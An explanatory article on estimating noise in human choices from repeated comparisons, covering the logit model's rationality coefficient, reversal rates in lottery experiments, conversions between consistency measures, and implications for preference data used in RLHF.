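# Measuring noise in human choices by asking the same question twice

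## What a repeated question can reveal

A repeated comparison is a question with two options that the same person answers more than once. If the second answer differs from the first, the person has chosen inconsistently, and an observer can tell this without knowing what either option is worth to them. By the 1920s, psychologists were using repeated comparisons to study how people judge weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. Experimenters later applied the method to gambles, and it is now used in producing training data for AI systems. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language model responses and, after a long delay, rated some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on what they were rating.

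Suppose a person is choosing between lottery A, which gives an 80% chance of £40, and lottery B, which gives a 35% chance of £100. At ten o'clock she picks A. At eleven she sees the same pair and picks B, although she has not won or lost any money in between and has been told nothing new about the lotteries. An annotator who prefers one chatbot answer before lunch and the other after it has done the same thing. Such switches are common. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, traces the evidence back to a 1951 experiment and points to later ones in which people switched between trials only minutes apart, with no change in their wealth or in anything else that obviously bore on the decision.

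### The logit model and its missing unit

If she can go either way, the natural description of her is a probability. Write p for her choice probability, the chance that she picks A on any one showing of this pair. Presumably p depends on how much better she likes one lottery than the other. Let u(A) and u(B) be what the lotteries are worth to her (their utilities), and let the utility gap be Δu = u(A) − u(B). Nobody observes this gap. The logit choice model connects it to her choices by the rule

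p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔu)).

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how strongly the gap affects her choice. When β = 1, she picks A 50% of the time if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. When β = 0, she picks each option half the time, whatever the gap. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the option she values more approaches 1.

The logit rule follows exactly if she perceives each utility with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and takes whichever option looks better at that moment, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on a reward function that an algorithm has inferred from people's judgments, often from their choices between two outputs. People in that field call the logit rule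 Boltzmann rationality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the rule differently. If all one knows about a chooser is that her choices are good enough on average, the logit rule adds the fewest further assumptions (technically, it has the highest entropy).

Algorithms that learn preferences need a noise assumption like this because people's answers contradict each other. No single set of utilities fits someone who strictly preferred A to B at ten o'clock and B to A at eleven. Once every possible answer has a probability, the algorithm can look for the utilities that make all the answers together most likely.

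But β and Δu enter the rule only as a product, so doubling β and halving every utility leaves p unchanged, because (2β)(Δu/2) = βΔu. If A is worth 2 to her and B is worth 1, with β = 1, the gap is 1 and p is 0.73. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, with β = 2, the gap is 0.5, but the product is still 1 and p is still 0.73. The same holds for every other pair of options, so someone who watched her make a million choices could not tell which description was true. Arguably neither is true until somebody fixes the units of utility. Standard theories of choice under risk do not fix those units. As Wilcox notes, one can add a constant to all of a person's utilities, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing what the theory says about their preferences. Adding a constant leaves Δu unchanged, but multiplying the utilities by a number also multiplies Δu by it, so β must be divided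 by that number to keep p the same.

Most modellers fix the scale by convention. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note, Bierlaire explains that it is common to set the scale to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it. But Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even if it cannot be identified, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. The usual model in preference learning likewise amounts to setting β = 1. Kaufmann and colleagues write that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a task where the researcher already knows what the options are worth.

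The same obstacle appears when researchers compare people. Suppose that price, speed and comfort all seem to affect one traveller's choices more than another's. The first traveller's choices may be less noisy, or that traveller may care more about all three. Some published papers claim to have separated the two explanations, but Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that these claims are wrong and that the goal is misguided.

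Setting β by convention can do harm if β varies between people or tasks, and there is reason to think it does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises the standard practice of treating β as one fixed number, and proposes a lower value wherever cognitive biases are likely to distort a judgment. An algorithm that sets β too high will treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they prefer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

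An older approach treats noise as a useful measuring tool. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone observed that one observer gives different judgments about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the observer's impression of each item fluctuates, and he used the spread of those fluctuations as his unit of measurement. (He used the normal curve where the logit model uses the logistic one, which makes little practical difference here.) In the simplest version of his scheme, two handwriting samples are one unit apart when the observer picks the better one about 76% of the time.

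Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a modern counterpart in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people's comparisons follow the Boltzmann rule with a given β, their choice probabilities reveal how large the differences in reward are. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order, since someone who picks A every time might like it slightly more than B or enormously more. Oddly, the noisy data therefore contain more information about reward. But the proof depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and it assumes an unlimited supply of answers in which every pair comes up many times. Most preference datasets are nothing like that, and adding a handful of repeats is a small first step towards it.

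### The chance of a changed answer

Show her the same pair twice, and suppose that her two answers are independent. This means that p is the same on both showings and that the first answer has no influence on the second. She can then reverse herself in two ways. She picks A and then B with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A with probability (1 − p)p. Adding the two gives the reversal rate

r = 2p(1 − p).

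For the chooser with p = 0.73, r is about 0.39.

The derivation does not depend on which lottery is better. If a researcher swaps the labels, p becomes 1 − p and r does not change. This is useful when no one knows which option is better, as with two moral verdicts or two paragraphs of prose.

A fully consistent chooser has p = 1 or p = 0, and in both cases r = 0. The formula can also be written as r = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², so r cannot exceed 0.5. It equals 0.5 only when p = 0.5, which means she is equally likely to choose either option. If participants changed well over half of their answers, and there were enough answers to rule out chance, then the independence assumption must have failed. Perhaps they remembered their first answers and deliberately switched.

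Between these extremes, r is easy to misread. Someone with p = 0.9 departs from her usual choice one time in ten, but her reversal rate is 0.18, nearly twice that, because the departure can fall on either showing. Someone with p = 0.6 has a reversal rate of 0.48, which is very hard to distinguish from a coin toss's 0.5 without a great many repeats. Showing one person a single pair twice reveals only whether she reversed her choice, so a researcher needs more showings, more pairs or more people to estimate a rate.

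### What the rate leaves open

Under the logit model, r alone does not measure how noisy a person is, because it depends only on the scaled gap x = β|Δu|. We can calculate x from an observed r, but we cannot separate it into β and |Δu|. If our chooser has β = 1, her reversal rate is almost exactly 0.50 for two lotteries that differ by 0.1 in utility and about 0.035 for two that differ by 4, even though her β is the same. People with different values of β can also have the same reversal rate. A person with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 reverses exactly as often as a person with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. So if patients reverse themselves more often over two similar treatments than over two very different ones, this does not show that the similar treatments made them noisier.

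A low reversal rate doesn't show good judgment either. Suppose she misreads lottery B's 35% as 85% every time. She will always pick B, so her reversal rate, and therefore her measured noise, will be zero. Something similar happens in the training of language models. Kaufmann and colleagues report evidence that human raters tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. A rater who is consistently misled by a confident tone will choose the same wrong answer each time. We can't tell from her repeated choices alone whether she is making a mistake or actually prefers assertive prose, because repeating a question detects only errors that vary from one showing to the next.

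### Preference reversals in economics

Economists also use the word "reversal" for the preference reversal phenomenon, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported it in 1971 in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They paired a bet with a high chance of a modest prize (the P-bet) with one with a lower chance of a bigger prize (the $-bet). People who chose the P-bet often then bid more for the $-bet. The opposite mismatch was rare, and Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, treat this asymmetry as the defining feature of the phenomenon.

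A preference reversal involves two different questions (which bet would you rather play, and what is each worth to you?), whereas a repeated comparison involves one question asked twice. A person can show a preference reversal and still answer the repeated question the same way every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a male student who did this. Bet A offered him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise a loss of 150. Bet B offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise a loss of 100. On average the two bets pay almost the same, about 385 points. The student chose B over A on all three occasions, so his reversal rate on the repeated choice was zero. Yet he bid more for A each time, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for it and always 400 for B.

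Lichtenstein, the interviewer, then walked him through the consequences. He would pay 550 points for A, swap it for B because he preferred B, and sell B back for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer, and the cycle could repeat. He saw the point and conceded that he might change something, but he still said he would be happier playing B. Noise in his choices does not explain this inconsistency.

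Loomes and Pogrebna combined the two ideas in a pair of experiments. The classic preference reversal largely disappeared when they worked out what bets were worth to people from repeated choices between a bet and a sum of money, but it came back strongly when they asked the same people for valuations more directly. Most participants' choices varied somewhat at random, but the reversal seems to come from how people answer pricing questions.

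### One person twice, or two people once

A single round of answers also cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person. Suppose 100 annotators each compare two chatbot answers once, and 70 of them pick the first. Every annotator might have a probability p = 0.7 of picking the first answer, or 70 of them might always pick the first and the other 30 always pick the second. In either case, two annotators drawn at random will disagree about 42% of the time. If everyone answers again, about 42% of the annotators in the first population will change their answer, while nobody in the second will.

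Thurstone's Case I concerns a single observer who judges each pair often enough to yield a proportion. In Case II, each member of a group judges every pair once, and the researcher treats the spread across the group as if it were the spread within one observer. Thurstone thought this was safe enough for practical purposes, provided that the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items. One would expect such a split on moral questions, or on political questions put to a chatbot.

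Annotation projects nonetheless mostly compare different people's labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that projects should also report intra-annotator agreement, which is how often an annotator gives an item the same label twice. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, observes that even researchers who treat disagreement as a useful signal usually compare different people at one point in time.

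People's agreement with their own earlier answers can be fairly close to their agreement with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators scored 60 images a second time. Their new scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. Perfectly consistent annotators would have had a correlation of 1 with their earlier scores, so some of the apparent disagreement between people came from each person's own inconsistency. Five annotators are too few to estimate how much.

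Wilcox notes that microeconometricians usually think of the "noise" in a logit model as everything that the chooser can see and the researcher cannot, so it need not be inconsistency. A commuter who takes the slow train every day because her sister drives it would look noisy to a researcher who records only fares and journey times, but she would give the same answer if asked twice.

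## How often people reverse themselves in repeated lottery choices

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports the earliest of the experiments that Wilcox lists, run at Harvard in the spring of 1949. It used a game of poker dice to measure what small sums of money were worth to people. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016) describes the game. Each card showed a hand of five dice, such as 66431, and a prize. A participant could refuse the bet and win or lose nothing, or accept it and roll five dice. If his roll beat the hand on the card, he won the prize. Otherwise he lost 5 cents. The prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the experimenters told everyone the true odds. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) reports that participants got a dollar to gamble with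 at the start of each hour and that the testing took about four months.

Mosteller and Nogee offered the same bets repeatedly because they needed to find bets to which a participant was indifferent, and people don't show indifference in any obvious way. They borrowed Thurstone's approach and called a participant indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose a bet gives him a 1/3 chance of winning a prize and a 2/3 chance of losing 5 cents, and he accepts it half the time. Then (1/3) × u(prize) + (2/3) × (−1) must equal 0, so the prize has a utility of 2 for him.

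Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, reproduces the results for one participant, B-I, on bets with a 33% chance of winning. B-I never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents, and the acceptance rate rose smoothly in between. The bet breaks even on average at a prize of about 10 cents. By the formula r = 2p(1 − p), B-I's reversal rate was zero at 7 cents, 0.5 at whatever prize B-I accepted half the time, and zero at 16 cents. An experimenter who had offered only the 5-cent and 16-cent bets would have concluded that B-I was perfectly consistent. Comparisons of reversal rates across experiments therefore depend heavily on which bets each experiment offered.

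Ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen took part, and not all of them were as consistent as B-I. One undergraduate's behavior was "so erratic that no utility curve at all could be found". Davidson and colleagues worried that some people may like or dislike gambling for its own sake, which would distort any choice between a bet and no bet. That could change the prize at which B-I began to accept the bet, but it would not by itself make B-I less consistent. In later experiments with repeated questions, people mostly choose between two lotteries.

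### Eight experiments with repeated pairs

Stott collected reversal rates from eight later papers as background to a comparison of 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory, a prominent account of how people choose under risk. (The best-performing version used the logit rule.) In each experiment, people chose between the same two lotteries twice, and the reversal rate is how often an average participant changed their answer. Three of the papers are Camerer (1989, *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*), Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994, *Comonotonic Independence*), and Carbone and Hey (1995, *A Comparison of the Estimates of Expected Utility and Non-Expected-Utility Preference Functionals*). The other five are by Starmer and Sugden, Hey and Orme, Ballinger and Wilcox, Loomes and Sugden, and Abdellaoui, and the figures below for these five come from Stott's account.

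| Experiment | People | Repeated questions | Reversal rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer (1989) | 348 | 1 | 0.32 | |
| Starmer and Sugden (1989) | 283 | 1 | 0.26 | |
| Hey and Orme (1994) | 80 | 100 | about 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.50 across people |
| Wakker and colleagues (1994) | 84 | 24 | 0.33 | over 0.25 for 90% of people |
| Carbone and Hey (1995) | 40 | 42 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.40 across questions |
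| Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) | 120 | 25 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.30 across questions |
| Loomes and Sugden (1998) | 92 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.35 across people |
| Abdellaoui (2000) | 40 | 24 | 0.19 | |

Stott puts the usual range of reversal rates at 0.10 to 0.30, though two of the eight rates are slightly higher. The simple average of the eight is 0.23. Multiplying people by questions gives roughly 20,000 repeated comparisons. Weighting each experiment by its number of comparisons also gives an average of 0.23, although about 40% of the comparisons come from Hey and Orme.

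The original papers broadly support the table. Camerer reports that 31.6% of 348 people reversed their choice, and cites 26.5% for Starmer and Sugden. Each person in these two experiments repeated only one question, so the five-point difference could easily be chance. Wakker and colleagues report that the average participant gave the same answer on 67% of pairs, a reversal rate of 33%. The design Carbone and Hey describe implies 43 repeated pairs rather than Stott's 42, which makes no practical difference.

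Camerer calls the 31.6% reversal rate "distressingly close" to the 50% that random choice would produce. That seems too gloomy, because if everyone had the same probability of choosing their favoured lottery, this rate would put that probability at about 80%.

### Close pairs and easy pairs

The highest rate in the table, 0.33, comes from an experiment that Wakker and colleagues designed to produce changeable choices. They were testing whether people would switch lotteries when a prize common to both changed. Nobody would have switched if one lottery had been much better than the other, so they made the two lotteries in each experimental pair close in value. They also included "filler" pairs in which one lottery was clearly more attractive, and on those the same people's reversal rate was only 0.16. Wakker and colleagues think indifference explains part of the inconsistency, and they found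 a strong negative correlation (−0.78) between inconsistency and a measure of strength of preference.

The lowest rate, 0.12, comes from an experiment by Carbone and Hey, who did not seek out close pairs. They used a random number table to pick 44 lotteries in four groups of eleven, and within each group they used every pair in which neither lottery dominated the other. (One lottery dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some level.) They repeated each pair with left and right swapped, shuffled the questions, and asked them all in one session. Some of the pairs must have been easy. The rate may also have been lower because about half of the participants had already ranked all 44 lotteries from best to worst on another day, though Carbone and Hey saw no sign that task order affected behaviour.

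These reversal rates don't justify concluding that the participants in one experiment were nearly three times as noisy as those in the other. The filler pairs alone halved one group's reversal rate. Wakker and colleagues also used lotteries with three possible prizes, which may be harder to compare than the two-prize lotteries that Stott describes as typical. The choice of which questions to count matters too. The rate for Loomes and Sugden leaves out pairs in which one lottery dominates the other, and including these easy pairs would presumably have lowered it.

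Reversal rates also differ between questions within an experiment. On one of Carbone and Hey's pairs, 16 of 40 people (40%) changed their answer, compared with about five expected at the average rate, and on another pair nobody did. Rates varied less across Ballinger and Wilcox's questions, from 0.11 to 0.30. With 120 people answering each question, sampling error could account for much of that range.

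### Differences between people

Wakker and colleagues found that over 90% of their 84 participants were inconsistent at least 25% of the time, although "at least 20%" would be safer because the relevant bar of their histogram is centred on 25%. The average rate of 0.33 therefore did not come from a minority who chose at random while everyone else was highly consistent.

It is harder to say how much people really differ, because a rate based on a few dozen questions is noisy. If all of these participants had the same underlying reversal rate of 0.33, their measured rates over 24 repeated pairs each would still have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard deviation in the histogram is about 12, so chance could explain most of the apparent variation. Loomes and Sugden's range of 0.00 to 0.35 across people is not much wider than 92 identical people answering 40 repeated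 questions would produce.

Hey and Orme provide much better evidence, because each of their participants answered 100 questions twice. With that many questions, a person whose underlying reversal rate was 0.25 would usually have a measured rate between about 0.17 and 0.33. The measured rates in their study ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, so at least one participant never changed an answer and at least one changed half of them, as would be expected from choosing at random. Chance cannot plausibly explain that range, but differences in utility gaps may have contributed to it as well as differences in noise.

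### Money and the gap between showings

Real stakes clearly did not eliminate reversals, although economists often suspect that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. Camerer tested this on MBA students at the Wharton School. One group of 179 students received $2 for taking part and played none of the gambles. The others played one of the lotteries they had chosen for real money, with up to $10 to win or lose. They were no more consistent than the students who played nothing, and they took no longer to decide. With one repeated question per person, this comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Starmer and Sugden similarly found a reversal rate of 0.27 when they reduced the payment, against 0.26 otherwise.

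The time between the showings mattered more in Camerer's data. Of the 30 people who saw the repeat immediately, 13.3% reversed. Of the 112 who saw it after no more than three other pairs, a group that includes those 30, 24.1% reversed. By subtraction, about 35% of the other 236 people, who saw the repeat later, reversed. Camerer suggests that poor memory contributes to the reversals. People who saw the repeat immediately could remember their first answer and give it again, even if they would not have reached it a second time.

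These experiments show no sign that people reverse themselves much more often after a week than after several minutes, even though most have forgotten what they chose by then. Hey and Orme waited seven to ten days and found a reversal rate of about 0.25. Wilcox lists four of the experiments in the table as having only minutes between trials (Camerer, Starmer and Sugden, Ballinger and Wilcox, and Loomes and Sugden), and their rates average 0.24. The comparison is weak because the experiments used different lotteries. Hey (2001), which Wilcox also lists, spread its repeats over days too.

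Camerer included the repeated question mainly to find out how much error to expect when testing theories of choice. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, implies that someone who takes the safer lottery in one pair must also do so in certain related pairs. In one such test, 83% of 58 people did what the theory requires. Noise could account for most of the other 17%, since 13.3% of people changed their answer when the second pair was identical to the first.

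But random errors should go in both directions about equally often, and here 14% of people moved from the safer lottery to the riskier one while only 3% moved the other way. That is about eight people against two, too few to support a firm conclusion. Camerer also found lopsided results in most other tests of this kind, which suggests that the switches reflected real preferences as well as noise.

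### Repeated health questions

Researchers have found broadly similar levels of consistency outside laboratory lottery experiments. In one set of health choices, people repeated their answer 70.8% of the time on questions that researchers had chosen to make them nearly indifferent between the options. The figure was 80.5% in a study of social risk and 57.9% in a Kenyan survey that offered three alternatives per question.

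These groups can't reliably be ranked by how carefully they answered, because their questions differed in difficulty. The 70.8% comes from questions that were meant to be hard, so the closest comparison among the lottery experiments is the 67% that Wakker and colleagues found on their close pairs. Easier questions would have produced a higher figure from the same people. There is also no common unit for comparing utility gaps between treatments, social risks and lotteries.

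Another problem with the Kenyan figure is that three alternatives give people more ways to disagree with themselves. If someone picks the alternatives with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, her two answers match with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃². For a person choosing at random, this is one third, compared with one half when there are two alternatives. A rough remedy is to calculate how far the observed agreement is from random choice, as a percentage of the distance from random choice to perfect consistency. This is (57.9 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3), or 37%, for the Kenyan survey and (67 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 34%, for the close lottery pairs. By this measure the Kenyan answers are slightly more consistent, although their raw agreement rate is lower.

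The remedy is rough because careless people may not choose at random. Someone who always ticks the first box will give the same answer every time if the options stay in the same order.

### Putting published figures on one scale

Even when every question has two options, researchers report consistency in different ways. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching answers over two showings. We subtract it from 100% to get the reversal rate, so the 70.8% above becomes 0.29. When people answer more than twice, researchers may instead report how often a person's answers to a question were not all the same. This share grows with the number of showings, even if the people and questions stay the same.

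Take three showings of one pair, with independent answers. The person gives three matching answers if she picks A every time, with probability p³, or B every time, with probability (1 − p)³. The chance that her answers do not all match is therefore

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p) = 1.5r.

If 22% of triples are inconsistent, the pairwise reversal rate is 0.22/1.5, or about 0.15. These people therefore reversed themselves less often than the participants in seven of the eight experiments in Stott's table. Comparing the 22% directly with the table's rates would make them look like typical lottery choosers.

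This conversion is more robust than its derivation suggests. If three answers to a two-option question do not all match, two agree and the third differs from both, so exactly two of the three possible pairs of answers differ. The average pairwise reversal rate is therefore always two thirds of the share of inconsistent triples, even if the answers influence each other or some pairs of lotteries are much closer than others.

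For four showings of one pair, the same reasoning gives

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴ = 2r − r²/2.

To go the other way from a published share F of inconsistent quadruples, we solve for r and get r = 2 − √(4 − 2F). The differences are large enough to mislead a reader who compares headline figures:

| Reversal rate (two showings) | Not all the same in three | Not all the same in four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.195 |
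| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.555 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Unlike the conversion for triples, the one for quadruples requires independent answers, and it is exact only for a single pair or for pairs that all have the same reversal rate. Suppose a person never reverses on half of the pairs and answers the other half at random. Her average reversal rate is 0.25, but 43.75% of her quadruples will be inconsistent, for which the formula gives a rate of 0.23. The error is small here, and we can avoid it if the researchers report how the answers split. In a three-to-one split, the answers differ in three of the six pairs of showings, and in a two-to-two split they differ in four. So the average reversal rate is half the share of three-to-one splits plus two thirds of the share of two-to-two splits. In this example those shares are 25% and 18.75%, which give the correct rate of 0.25.

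## Converting a reversal rate into logit noise

We can calculate the scaled gap, x = β|Δu|, from the reversal rate for two showings. The scaled gap is the distance between the options relative to the noise in the person's choices. The method below applies only to one pair, or to several pairs that are equally hard for her. It assumes that her two answers are independent and that she never answers at random out of inattention.

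If she answered one pair dozens of times, we could estimate p from the share of times she picked A. But most experiments show each pair only a few times. The reversal rate is then more useful, because we can average it over many pairs without knowing which option she tends to favour in each.

### From r to x

Let p be the probability of her more likely answer, so that p is at least 0.5. Under the logit model, she gives that answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the other answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(x)). Multiplying the two gives

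p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)).

The sum exp(x) + exp(−x) equals 2 cosh x, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Since r = 2p(1 − p),

r = 1/(1 + cosh x).

When x = 0, cosh x is 1 and r is 0.5. As x grows, r falls towards zero.

To go from r to x, it is easiest to find p first. The equation r = 2p(1 − p) has two solutions, and the larger one is

p = (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2.

Then x is the log-odds of the more likely answer, x = ln(p/(1 − p)). If r = 0.32, for example, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8. She gives her usual answer four times as often as the other, so x = ln 4, or 1.39.

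| Reversal rate (r) | Probability of the usual answer (p) | Odds of the usual answer | Scaled gap (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.854 | 5.8 to 1 | 1.76 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.947 | 18 to 1 | 2.89 |

The reversal rates in Stott's eight lottery experiments ran from 0.12 to 0.33. If the pairs in each experiment had been equally hard, which they were not, x would have been between about 1.3 and 2.7. For small rates x is close to ln(2/r), so halving the rate adds only about 0.7 to x rather than doubling it.

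The r in these formulas must come from people who answered the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which two different annotators disagree exceeds this reversal rate by half of a term for persistent disagreement between annotators. The annotators who split 70 to 30 but never changed their answers disagree with each other 42% of the time, and using that rate as r would give an x of 0.85 even though each of them is perfectly consistent.

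The conversion also depends on the shape of the noise. According to *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), the most popular choices are the logistic curve, which gives the logit model, and the normal curve, which gives the probit model. The probit model uses the z-score of the same p instead of its log-odds, so r = 0.25 gives a gap of 1.05 standard deviations of noise.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that choices alone cannot confirm that either noise shape is right. If the noise is lopsided, a person can choose her less-valued option more than half the time. This happens if her errors usually favor that option slightly and occasionally count heavily against it. The logit model rules this out by assumption.

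### Rates of zero and rates above one half

If someone never reverses, the formula gives p = 1, and the log-odds are infinite. Although no finite x produces a true reversal rate of zero, a finite x can easily produce no reversals in a small sample. Someone with x = 4 reverses about 3.5% of the time, so she has roughly a 24% chance of showing no reversals in 40 repeated comparisons. It is better to report a lower bound on x than an infinite estimate. If a person's true reversal rate were 7.2%, which corresponds to x of about 3.2, she would have only a 5% chance of showing no reversals in 40 comparisons, so we can be fairly confident that x is at least that high.

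An observed rate above 0.5 makes 1 − 2r negative, so the equation has no solution. The usual remedy is to set x to 0, which brings the model closest to the data. This is reasonable if someone reverses 27 times out of 50, since an indifferent person could easily do that by chance.

The remedy introduces a bias, though. An indifferent person is just as likely to reverse 23 times out of 50 as 27 times, and 23 reversals give an x of 0.58. Chance can push the estimate above zero but not below it, so a group of completely indifferent people will have an average x above zero.

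### From x to β

The scaled gap x has no units, so if we measure value in dollars, β is a rate per dollar. Suppose that one option is worth $2 more to her than the other and her reversal rate is 0.25. Then x is 1.76, and β is 1.76/2, or 0.88 per dollar. We can use β to predict her reversal rate on other pairs. If two options were worth $4 apart to her, x would be 3.53 and she would reverse about 5.5% of the time. At a $1 gap she would reverse about 41% of the time. If we did not know that the original gap was $2, we could not make either prediction, because the reversal rate alone gives us x but not β.

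*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) states this as a theorem. The paper studies an AI system that learns from several "teachers" who differ in β, and shows that the log-odds of a teacher's choice give β up to an unknown multiple. Dividing by the utility gap, if it is known, gives β itself. In one example the teachers are COVID-19 tests, which "choose" correctly when they detect an infection. If the utility gap between an infected and an uninfected patient is 1, β is 0.36 for a symptom survey that detects about 59% of infections, 1.32 for an antigen test that detects about 79%, and 2.54 for a PCR test that detects about 93%. If the gap were 10, the same detection rates would give β values ten times smaller, but the PCR test's β would still be about seven times the survey's.

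Freedman and colleagues also tested the procedure in simulation, with one almost random teacher (β = 0.01) and one with β = 1. They rescaled each pair of estimates so that the larger was 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061. They describe the estimates as accurate, but that description seems generous, because the typical error is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The utility gap is much harder to know with people. A difference in average payout may not match the difference in what the options are worth to someone. The woman described earlier, for example, picks an 80% chance of £40 over a 35% chance of £100 73% of the time, even though the first lottery pays £32 on average and the second pays £35. A researcher who took £3 as her utility gap and saw only her reversal rate of 0.39 would report a β of about 0.33 per pound. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the rate, because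 r is the same whichever lottery she favours.

She may also lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* allows for this when it fits logit curves to choices between sooner and later payments of different sizes. Each curve has a slope, β per dollar, and an offset, the difference in dollars at which the person is indifferent. Suppose an option needs a 50-cent advantage before she is indifferent. A $2 advantage then acts like $1.50, and an x of 1.76 implies a β of 1.18 per dollar, not 0.88. Researchers can estimate both the slope and the offset if they vary the payoff difference.

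They cannot do so from choices whose payoffs they do not know. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calls such leanings defaults, and proves that any set of rewards and any β can fit any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are chosen to match.

Another approach is to ask people what each option is worth and subtract. But stated valuations are noisy too, and in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) see no reason to expect them to be as noisy as choices. Valuations also may not reflect the same preferences as choices do. When O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed data from people who had both chosen and stated values, they rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. That test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, and their weaker tests on group averages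 usually found no conflict. Still, subtracting valuations can give a gap with the wrong sign, as it did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who always bid more for one bet but always chose the other.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, supplement comparisons with two labels for each chatbot response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. They prove that if the noise is normal, the probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine both the response's average quality and the spread of the noise around it.

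Suppose the thresholds are one unit apart, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its average quality then equals the high threshold, and the low threshold is one standard deviation below that, so the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. The unit is still a convention, but it no longer depends on the noise. The method would work across people only if "good enough" and "excellent" meant the same thing to each of them. Fang and colleagues did not face this problem, because they generated their threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges.

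### Comparing two people

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each answer the same set of pairs twice. Ruth reverses 18% of the time and Daniel 32%, so x is 2.20 for her and 1.39 for him. Ruth's β is about 1.6 times Daniel's only if the options are equally far apart in value for both of them.

Ruth and Daniel could instead be equally noisy, with Daniel closer to indifference. If his utility gaps were 63% the size of Ruth's, the same β would produce both reversal rates. Daniel could even be less noisy than Ruth, despite changing his mind more often. If the options differed in value by $4 for Ruth and $1 for Daniel, her β would be 0.55 per dollar and his would be 1.39.

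Giving both people the same pairs does not solve the problem. Freedman and colleagues can compare teachers on a shared pair because they assume all the teachers have the same utility function. That assumption is fine for COVID tests, but two people can easily differ over how much better one novel or medical treatment is than another.

Some experiments make certain choices harder than others by design. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, used seven steps to find each participant's point of indifference between two money lotteries, adjusting a prize after every choice. When participants repeated a choice from the last step, they gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. *Ambiguity preferences for health* used a similar procedure but repeated the third step, and found 76% agreement. These figures convert to x values of 1.53 and 1.82, which would make the second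 group's β about 19% higher if the gaps were equal. But the second group's gaps were probably larger, because people were probably further from indifference at the earlier step. Both papers cite closeness to indifference as a reason to accept their reversal rates.

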